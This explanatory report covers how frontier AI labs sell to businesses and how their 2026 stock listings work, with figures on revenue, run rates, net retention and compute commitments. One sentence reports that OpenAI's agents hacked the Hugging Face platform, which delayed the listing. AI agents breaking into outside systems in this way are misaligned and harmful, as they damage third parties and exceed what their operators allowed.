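# Enterprise sales at frontier AI labs before and after their stock market listings

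## What do frontier AI labs sell to companies, and what does a stock market listing involve?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021 and makes the Claude models. Both make money by selling access to their models, increasingly to other companies. In November 2026, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. OpenAI has prepared to hold its own.

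A listed lab decides when its models are safe enough to release, while its outside shareholders want sales to grow. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the first day of trading that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. To judge such a promise, readers need to know what the labs sell, how they count revenue, and what a listing requires them to disclose.

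### What the labs sell

A company can pay to use a lab's models through its own software, through employee accounts, or through agents that carry out whole tasks.

Labs sell raw access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. The lab bills by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The customer pays for the tokens it sends and, usually at a higher rate, for the tokens the model writes. Stronger models cost more per token. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based pricing, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. That stock notice is machine-written, so it is weak evidence for the share of revenue, but usage-based pricing is standard across the industry.

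Labs charge for employee accounts by the seat, which gives one person access to a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually at a fixed monthly price. The customer pays the same whether the employee asks two questions a week or two hundred a day. Because the lab bears the added cost of heavy use, it normally caps usage.

Agents are programs in which a model works towards a goal over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write, run and correct software. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does similar work on office tasks, such as drafting a report from a folder of documents. An agent rereads much of its material at each step, so a single instruction can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a chat question. Because a flat monthly fee suits this usage poorly, labs tend to include some agent use in a seat and charge for the rest by the token. This makes the revenue consumption-based,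 meaning it depends on how much the customer uses.

In a hypothetical example with made-up prices, an analyst at an insurer with 3,000 employees pays $20 a month for her own subscription. The lab earns $240 a year from her and has no contract with the insurer. Her department likes the results and buys 40 seats at $30 a month each. The insurer now pays the lab $1,200 a month, and an administrator can add or remove users.

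Next, the insurer's programmers connect a model to the claims system through the API. The system handles 50,000 claims a month, and each claim takes 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The month's 400 million input tokens cost $1,200 at $3 per million, and its 50 million output tokens cost $750 at $15 per million, for a total of $1,950. Then 100 programmers start to use a coding agent. Each uses 200 million tokens a month at an average price of $1 per million, which is low because labs discount text that the model rereads. The agent adds $20,000 to the monthly bill, about ten times the cost of the claims system.

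The insurer is now spending about $280,000 a year in several separate places, and its purchasing department steps in. It signs a company-wide contract for 3,000 seats at $25 a month, which comes to $900,000 a year, and promises to spend at least $600,000 a year on tokens. The customer that began at $240 is now worth $1.5 million a year to the lab, and more if its token spending exceeds the minimum.

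### Two measures of revenue

Run-rate revenue, which the labs also call annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Suppose the insurer's contract begins on 1 October. Seats bring in $75,000 every month, while token use brings in $30,000 in October, $40,000 in November and $50,000 in December. December's total is $125,000, so the run rate is twelve times that, or $1.5 million. The lab's actual revenue from the contract that calendar year is $345,000. Both figures are correct, but the contract would bring in $1.5 million over a year only if monthly revenue averaged December's level.

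No accounting standard sets how to scale recent sales up to a yearly run rate. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Another lab with the same sales could get a different run rate by projecting from a busier week or a longer period. The gap between run rate and actual revenue is wide for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat, while its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100*. Investors still trade on run rates, and Wheatley (2026) described one such episode in October in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much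 lower*.

Net revenue retention is what a fixed group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier. Suppose a lab had three business customers last year: an insurer that spent $0.3 million, a bank that spent $1.2 million and a retailer that spent $0.5 million, for a total of $2 million. This year the insurer spends $1.5 million, the bank spends $0.9 million and the retailer has left. The group now spends $2.4 million, so net revenue retention is 120%. Spending by new customers does not count, because they were not in the original group.

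A figure above 100% means that revenue would grow even if the lab signed no new customers. It can also hide customers who leave or cut their spending. In the example, one of the three customers left and another spent less, but the insurer's increased spending made up for both.

### How a US listing works

A company that wants to list in the United States must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. The main part of the registration document, Form S-1, is the prospectus, which describes the company and is what investors rely on.

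**The confidential draft.** Most companies begin by sending the SEC a draft registration statement that the public cannot see. SEC staff comment on it and the company revises it, all without the draft appearing on the SEC's public database, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. The company doesn't have to disclose anything to the public at this stage. It may announce the draft, but only with basic details. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had submitted a draft and had not set a price or a number of shares. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the presentations where it pitches the shares to investors.

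In the public S-1, the company must provide audited accounts, describe its business and risks, and disclose top executives' pay, the names of large shareholders and how it intends to use the money. Investors can sue over material misstatements. The SEC checks whether the disclosure is complete, not whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the securities. It did not yet give the price or the number of shares. WGCU reported that Anthropic devoted dozens of pages of the prospectus to risks, including the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

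**Amendments.** The company then files corrected versions that answer the SEC's comments, update the accounts and fill in missing details. The most important addition for investors is a price range, which was $70 to $78 a share for Anthropic.

**Pricing.** Once the underwriters (the banks that buy the shares and resell them to investors) have collected orders, the company sets the final price and the SEC declares the registration effective. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The final prospectus must state the price, the number of shares and who is selling them. Anthropic (2026) put the total at 980 million shares, of which the company sold about 956 million and existing shareholders about 24 million.

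The first day of trading requires no new disclosure and brings the company no extra money. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, but Anthropic had already sold its own shares at $83, so the difference went to the investors who bought shares in the offering.

**Regular reports.** Once listed, a company must file a public report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters and on Form 10-K for the full year, according to Mondaq. It must also report certain major events within days, on Form 8-K. These forms do not require run-rate revenue or net revenue retention, so a lab can publish those measures when they are favorable and stop when they are not, unless leaving them out would mislead investors. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expected final rules from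 the SEC's current round of proposals in early 2027. If the SEC adopts the change, a lab that lists later could publish its accounts half as often as Anthropic must today.

### The listings of 2026

Chinese developers listed on a stock market before any American lab. Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* described it as the world's first developer of large language models to go public. Its rival MiniMax followed a day later (Space Daily, 2026). By June both were preparing additional listings in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

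Reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to list need a qualifier. Mint repeated a Reuters description of Anthropic as the first publicly traded company focused entirely on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the two Hong Kong listings. The Paypers called it the first *frontier* AI company to list, which is defensible if one considers the Chinese models too far behind the leading American ones to count as frontier.

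Even the narrower claim needs qualifying, because people who buy SpaceX stock are also buying part of an AI lab. Elon Musk's rocket company bought xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*, 2026). It then listed on 12 June at $135 a share and was worth more than $2 trillion at the first close (Michigan Public, 2026).

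| Company | First trading day | Raised at the offer price | First day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 8 January, Hong Kong | about $0.55 billion | closed up 12%, worth $7.4 billion |
| MiniMax | 9 January, Hong Kong | about $0.62 billion | rose as much as 78% during the day |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 12 June, Nasdaq | about $75 billion | closed up 19%, worth over $2 trillion |
| Anthropic | 19 November, Nasdaq | $81.3 billion | closed up 17%, worth about $1.3 trillion |

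Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, so the whole process took under six months. OpenAI announced its own draft on 8 June. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) said the company might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". WGCU reported that OpenAI had still been on track to list in 2026 until its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the plan after OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

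The 2027 date for OpenAI's listing comes mostly from reporters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference in the autumn that the company wanted to go public "when we feel is the right time for us", and Ryan added the date in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The Paypers reported that Brockman believed OpenAI would be ready by then. That is weaker than a plan to list in 2027, and Altman said in November that OpenAI would list "at some point". OpenAI's latest private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times.

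Published totals for Anthropic's offering range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, mostly because they include different share sales. The sale of 980 million shares at $83 each brought in $81.3 billion. The underwriters then used an option to buy 147 million more, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding those shares gives the $119.5 billion reported in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That total includes the roughly $2 billion that Anthropic's seven founders received for their own shares.

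Valuations of Anthropic also depend on which shares are counted. At the first day's close of $97.17, The Paypers valued the company at $1.3 trillion based on existing shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. The Straits Times gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion on 24 November, when the shares were just under $83. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gave $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when they were at $121.04. The share price had risen by 46% but the valuation by only about 5%, which makes sense only if The Straits Times used the diluted count and MarketWatch did not.

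### Anthropic's shares since the listing

Investors had been lowering their valuations of Anthropic for weeks before it listed. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers thought in early October that it might be worth $2 trillion, and that some were talking of $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Investors were more optimistic for about two days of trading after the debut. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the $83 offer price, after touching $75.61. Part of the fall came from a slump across technology shares, and analysts also pointed to the cost of data centres and to cheaper rival models that anyone can download. An early fall like this predicts little. Facebook, for example, dropped below its offer price on its second trading day in 2012.

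The shares hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November but closed at $126.00 on 4 December, 52% above the offer price, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The largest jump, almost 16%, came on 30 November, when several pieces of news coincided: index funds had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI had added it, an analyst forecast strong growth, and Amodei had postponed training the next large model by at least six weeks. One day's price isn't enough to separate their effects, but the delay plainly did not deter buyers.

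Two events in December could push Anthropic's share price in opposite directions. On 15 December a lock-up, an agreement that stops existing holders from selling, expires for up to 303 million shares, worth about $38 billion at the 4 December price. On 21 December Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index, and JPMorgan estimates that index funds will then have to buy about $12.7 billion of the stock. Anthropic has not yet published a periodic report as a listed company. It has already reported revenue up to September, so the first should be the annual report for 2026, due early in 2027.

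## How much do business customers pay the labs, and does it cover their costs?

In the third quarter of 2026, business customers paid Anthropic roughly $13.5 billion and OpenAI about $5 billion or a little more. Both figures are estimates, made by multiplying each lab's total revenue by the approximate share that comes from businesses. Anthropic's total revenue almost covered the cost of running the company that quarter, while OpenAI's covered less than half of its own costs.

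### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express's report on the October prospectus. It grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. The rest of this table comes from subtracting the known quarters from the half-year and full-year totals, except for the growth in the top row, which is based on the quarterly series in *Anthropic Aktie*.

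| Quarter | Revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.6 billion | about 77% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.05 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.7 billion | 131% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, because each percentage point takes more dollars. That doesn't fully explain the drop from 144% to 47%, because the dollar increase also shrank. But Anthropic also grew by only 48% in the last quarter of 2025, just before its two fastest quarters.

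Run-rate figures help to date the slowdown. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. It reached $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. It therefore grew about 9% over August and September together, then 14% in October alone. Three months at October's pace would compound to 48%, about the same growth as in the third quarter, so the slowdown had at least not worsened by the eve of the listing.

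### Anthropic's customers

Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $26 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Most of the remaining $7 billion presumably came from subscriptions. This split differs from the one between businesses and consumers, because companies also buy fixed-price seats and individual programmers also pay by the token. The analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share at roughly 80% of revenue. The estimate of $13.5 billion for the third quarter is based on that share.

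More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to 30 September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Of these, more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Financial Express reports that the $100,000 group includes more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

If every customer had paid only the minimum for its tier, they would have paid about $5.2 billion in total, while Anthropic's revenue for those twelve months was about $35 billion. Much of the difference came from a few very large accounts. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out at $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

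Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. In 2025, two customers accounted for a quarter of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. The five largest provided 36% in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. Their combined payments roughly doubled over that period, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion a quarter, but payments from all other customers more than quadrupled, from $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion.

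Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it counts paid about nine times as much in the latest quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier. The figure excludes new customers and fixed-price consumer plans, as Observer notes. Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, so the customers counted paid at most nine times that, or $12.4 billion, in the latest quarter. At least $4.5 billion of that quarter's revenue therefore came from newer customers and consumer plans.

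Net revenue retention is also slow to show that growth has stopped, because it compares spending with a year earlier. Suppose all those customers held their spending at the third-quarter level, after a year in which it had risen in step with Anthropic's total revenue. Net revenue retention would still be about 600% in the fourth quarter, because they spent so much less in late 2025. It would not fall to around 110% until the second quarter of 2027. Quarterly revenue figures give investors an earlier warning of a slowdown.

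### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaked accounts, executives' remarks and anonymous sources quoted by reporters. The best evidence is its audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Its 2025 revenue was still almost three times Anthropic's.

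Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. OpenAI's revenue then grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic grew about as fast, but OpenAI started from a smaller base.

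Run rates cover a longer period. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, excluding licensing income from Microsoft and large one-off deals (The Tech Portal, *OpenAI doubles annual revenue to $10Bn from $5.5Bn in December 2024*, 2025). It passed $25 billion the following winter (Channels TV, *OpenAI Tops $25bn In Annualised Revenue*, 2026). Financial Express gives the August figure, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* gives Anthropic's figure for early 2026.

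| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | about $9 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $19 billion |
| July–August 2026 | above $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | just under $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Latest | $50 billion (30 November) | $81 billion (31 October) |

OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, Hindustan Times reported. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September after the well-received GPT-6.

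Business customers provide a growing share of OpenAI's revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in April that their share had risen from about 20% when she joined in 2024 to 40%, as WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026) reported. She expected it to reach half by the end of the year. In September she said it had already reached roughly half by mid-year, according to CNA's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*.

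Enterprise revenue also grew by 32% from June to July, while total annualised revenue grew by 20%. If business customers provided half of revenue in June, they would have provided about 55% in July. They probably provide most of OpenAI's revenue now, though Friar claimed no more than half.

### Are the two companies' figures comparable?

The largest known difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue accounting is in how they count sales through cloud providers, which rent out computing power and resell the labs' models. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). This is called gross accounting. OpenAI uses net accounting for sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It records only its own share, which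 The Decoder puts at 20%, so a $100 sale would add $20 to its revenue.

American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the product and is responsible to the customer for it. Anthropic considers itself the seller even when customers buy through a cloud provider, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller on Azure. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. The choice matters more for Anthropic than for most companies because cloud providers' marketplaces handled 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

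OpenAI has criticized how Anthropic calculates its run rate. In April, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in a leaked memo that Anthropic overstated the figure by about $8 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that this correction would have cut Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, just below OpenAI's $24 billion. Dresser also argued that OpenAI's measures were closer to the standards a listed company has to meet, but Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* concluded that OpenAI's measure fell short of those standards too.

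Dresser's claim amounts to an overstatement of 27%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net accounting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. Both sources may be biased, since Dresser was competing with Anthropic for customers and the other source seems to be close to the company. The dispute no longer affects which company has more revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion with the smaller correction and $12.4 billion with Dresser's, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

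Another way to compare the labs is to put OpenAI's revenue on a gross basis. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $303 million of revenue from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, gross accounting would have added Microsoft's 80%, or about $1.2 billion, which is 9% of OpenAI's revenue for the year. On this rough test, switching methods changes either lab's revenue by about a tenth.

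Attempts to correct for the difference have caused new errors. In late September, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, after growing more than 70% since the start of July (CNA, *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). Nine days later, the Financial Times put it near $50 billion, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with investors.

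Accounts of the mistake differ. In Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, a person familiar with the matter said the higher figure counted partner sales gross, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. Business Today reported that investors had taken an August figure of $40 billion and added 70%.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower run rate of $50 billion. If the run rate grew 70% to reach that level, it was about $29 billion at the start of July, which fits second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. If it grew 70% to nearly $70 billion, it would have started at about $40 billion, well above what OpenAI was earning by its own accounting. Quarterly revenue is therefore safer for comparing the labs, although their cloud accounting still differs.

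### What the revenue has to cover

The labs' largest cost is compute, the processing capacity they use to train new models and run existing ones for customers. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion. Of this spending, Jacobs attributes $19.18 billion to research and development, $7.5 billion to the direct cost of serving users, and $5.73 billion to sales and marketing. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $20.92 billion. About half of the spending went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, according to capefearadvisors.

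OpenAI's revenue exceeded the direct cost of serving users by about $5.6 billion, so its losses came from other costs, mainly research. If a frontier lab cut research to become profitable, as a company in another industry might, it would soon be selling an outdated model. OpenAI's sales have been flat since October, which suggests that customers react quickly to a model that disappoints them.

OpenAI's losses grew in 2026, but more slowly than its revenue. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters, so costs rose by about $4.1 billion.

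Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Its compute and infrastructure costs were 251% of revenue in early 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter they rose to 58% of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the reversal, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. It also booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter.

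The compute bill matters more, because it will recur. It rose by about $4.3 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so compute took up about 80% of the additional revenue. Anthropic has said that customer demand exceeds its available capacity, and that it expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%.

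Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, three times its revenue. Of that loss, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the company's valuation then triples, the investor is entitled to shares worth $3 billion. Under accounting rules, the company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

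The faster Anthropic's valuation rose, the bigger its reported loss became, because of a charge on its convertible notes. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports a net loss of $8.3 billion in 2024 and $41.9 billion in 2025. The blog thezvi argues that investors should treat the notes as already converted and ignore the charge. That is reasonable for judging whether the business covers its costs, but conversion leaves other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

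The operating loss for the same nine months was only $1.3 billion. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that about 4% more revenue or 7% less spending on compute would have eliminated it. He thought holding that margin while adding capacity would be harder.

### Fixed commitments and variable income

Anthropic has to book much of its compute years before it knows how much customers will use. It reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It must pay $70.7 billion of the later figure in the year to 30 September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Much of the rest runs to 2045. Mint reported another $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

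Most of this spending does not depend on sales. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, and Rijo puts its commitment to Google at $121.3 billion. Anthropic must make these payments largely regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to The Indian Express. But either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel agreements worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

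Customers have made far fewer commitments in return. Some large ones have agreed to minimum spending over one or more years, but others can cut their bills at any time by using Claude less. Anthropic could therefore lose revenue within days and still owe the same amount for compute, while a traditional software company that sells annual subscriptions has months to adjust when customers lose interest.

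October's run rate gives a sense of the scale. Suppose Anthropic earned $81 billion over the coming year, with the same 79% share from usage. That would be $64 billion from usage and $17 billion from subscriptions. The $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027 would leave $10.3 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. Now suppose usage fell by 25%:

| | Usage holds | Usage falls by 25% |
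|---|---|---|
| Usage-based revenue | $64 billion | $48 billion |
| Other revenue | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Total revenue | $81 billion | $65 billion |
| Commitments due | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Left for all other costs | $10.3 billion | –$5.7 billion |

A fall of 16% would use up the whole $10.3 billion. This example leaves out the growth Anthropic expects. Customers' minimum commitments would reduce the loss, and some costs, including cloud providers' fees, would fall with sales. But even with usage unchanged, $10.3 billion would not cover Anthropic's other costs, which ran at more than $5 billion a quarter in the summer, excluding the donation charge. Anthropic made its own commitments on the assumption that sales would keep growing.

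Committing to less compute would also be risky. Anthropic would have to turn customers away or pay the higher short-term prices that contributed to its third-quarter loss.

Anthropic could survive a bad year, but a shortfall lasting several years would be far more dangerous. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its November share sales brought in more than $110 billion. According to thezvi, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

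OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic on these figures. Hindustan Times put OpenAI's compute commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, 15 times its run rate. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are less than six times its run rate. OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, but it was losing over $10 billion a quarter.

### Will the growth last?

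Optimists point out that demand still exceeds supply. If Anthropic is turning away work for lack of compute, more capacity should bring in more revenue. Its customers are also using more of its products, which should make it harder for them to leave. In the third quarter, more than half of customers spending $100,000 or more used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

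The slowdown at Anthropic also coincided with faster growth at OpenAI. Together the two labs earned about $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 48%. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's weaker summer mainly to its models temporarily falling behind in quality, and expected growth to pick up after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. The run rate rose in October, which fits that explanation, but a single month is weak evidence.

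Sceptics reply that customers who return to a lab for a better model can also leave it for a better one elsewhere. The analyst interviewed by Morningstar called Anthropic's revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Overall demand for AI could keep growing while any one lab loses sales, and each lab has to meet its own compute commitments. OpenAI went from a surge in September to no growth in October and November.

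Companies may also decide that they are spending too much on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, published in June by the consultancy Bain, in which many reported disappointing savings from AI. OpenAI's Altman called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so complaints about cost had not yet stopped companies from spending more. Companies could still cut back later, particularly in a recession, because usage-based bills are easy to reduce.

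Price competition makes the outlook harder to judge. Friar said that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% and that usage then rose about tenfold. If customers' mix of use stayed the same, revenue from Luna about doubled while OpenAI processed about ten times as many tokens. Lower prices can therefore increase revenue and still leave a lab worse off, unless the cost of running the model falls almost as fast as the price.

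Anthropic told investors that growth in its run rate "is expected to decline over time" (finanzen.at, *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?*, 2026). It also expects to lose some revenue by blocking customers who break its rules. These customers provided an estimated 5% to 7% of sales in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts still forecast fast growth. *Anthropic Aktie* gives a consensus revenue forecast of $54.6 billion for 2026 and $126.9 billion for 2027, with 2027 estimates ranging from $105.0 billion to $153.9 billion. The 2026 forecast looks cautious because it requires $21.4 billion in the fourth quarter, and three months at October's level would bring in $20.3 billion without any further growth.

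The forecasts for 2027 are harder to assess, but Anthropic's compute commitments show how much its revenue needs to grow. It has agreed to pay an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter, it came close to breaking even while spending 58% of its revenue on compute. At that share, paying $117 billion a year would require revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly two and a half times October's run rate. The most optimistic forecast puts revenue at almost that annual rate by the last quarter of 2027. Under the consensus forecast for that year, $117 billion would be 92% of revenue.

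## How have the labs built their own sales forces?

OpenAI's commercial organisation had roughly 1,200 people in August 2026, according to Forlini's *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (2026). Anthropic's sales staff has been growing faster than its technical staff. Together, the two labs also employ about 800 engineers who work inside customers' organisations.

The labs need many salespeople, even though anyone can start using ChatGPT or Claude without speaking to one, because a contract worth $1 million a year needs approval from people who may never have used the product. Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from usage, so a new contract brings in little until the customer's employees and software start using the model. Some of the new staff win contracts, and others get customers to use what they have bought.

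### How a direct sale proceeds

In a direct sale, the lab's own staff deal with the customer without an intermediary. Demand usually exists before sales talks begin. At the insurer in the earlier example, an analyst, her department and the programmers were all paying for a model before the purchasing department got involved. The lab can see this in its records as a growing number of accounts with email addresses from the same company. Then either the lab contacts the insurer, or the insurer contacts the lab because it wants one bill and some control over what employees upload.

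Anthropic uses software to sort most of these enquiries, according to *How Anthropic Rebuilt Its Sales Org From Scratch When Demand Went Vertical*, a promotional write-up of a May 2026 talk by Eleanor Dorfman, who runs its commercial and industries sales team. The software looks up information about each company, and Claude helps judge how promising the enquiry is. A chatbot then guides some buyers through a self-service route to an enterprise contract with invoices and staff training. For the others, a junior salesperson checks the enquiry again and hands it to an account executive, who is responsible for winning the customer.

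The account executive has to find out who decides whether to buy. At the insurer, that might be the heads of claims and IT, the finance chief and a data protection officer, each with different worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI are Hiring GTM Roles More Than Anything Else*, from the trade newsletter GTMnow, describes long negotiations with buying committees drawn from several divisions. The account executive typically aims for a modest first contract and expands it later.

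A solutions architect, a technical specialist on the sales side, works out how the model would connect to the customer's systems and helps run a trial. The insurer might give the model a thousand old claims for which the insurer knows the correct outcomes, then compare the error rate and cost per claim with those of its current process. The trial also gives both sides their first good estimate of how many tokens the full system would use, and therefore what the contract should be worth.

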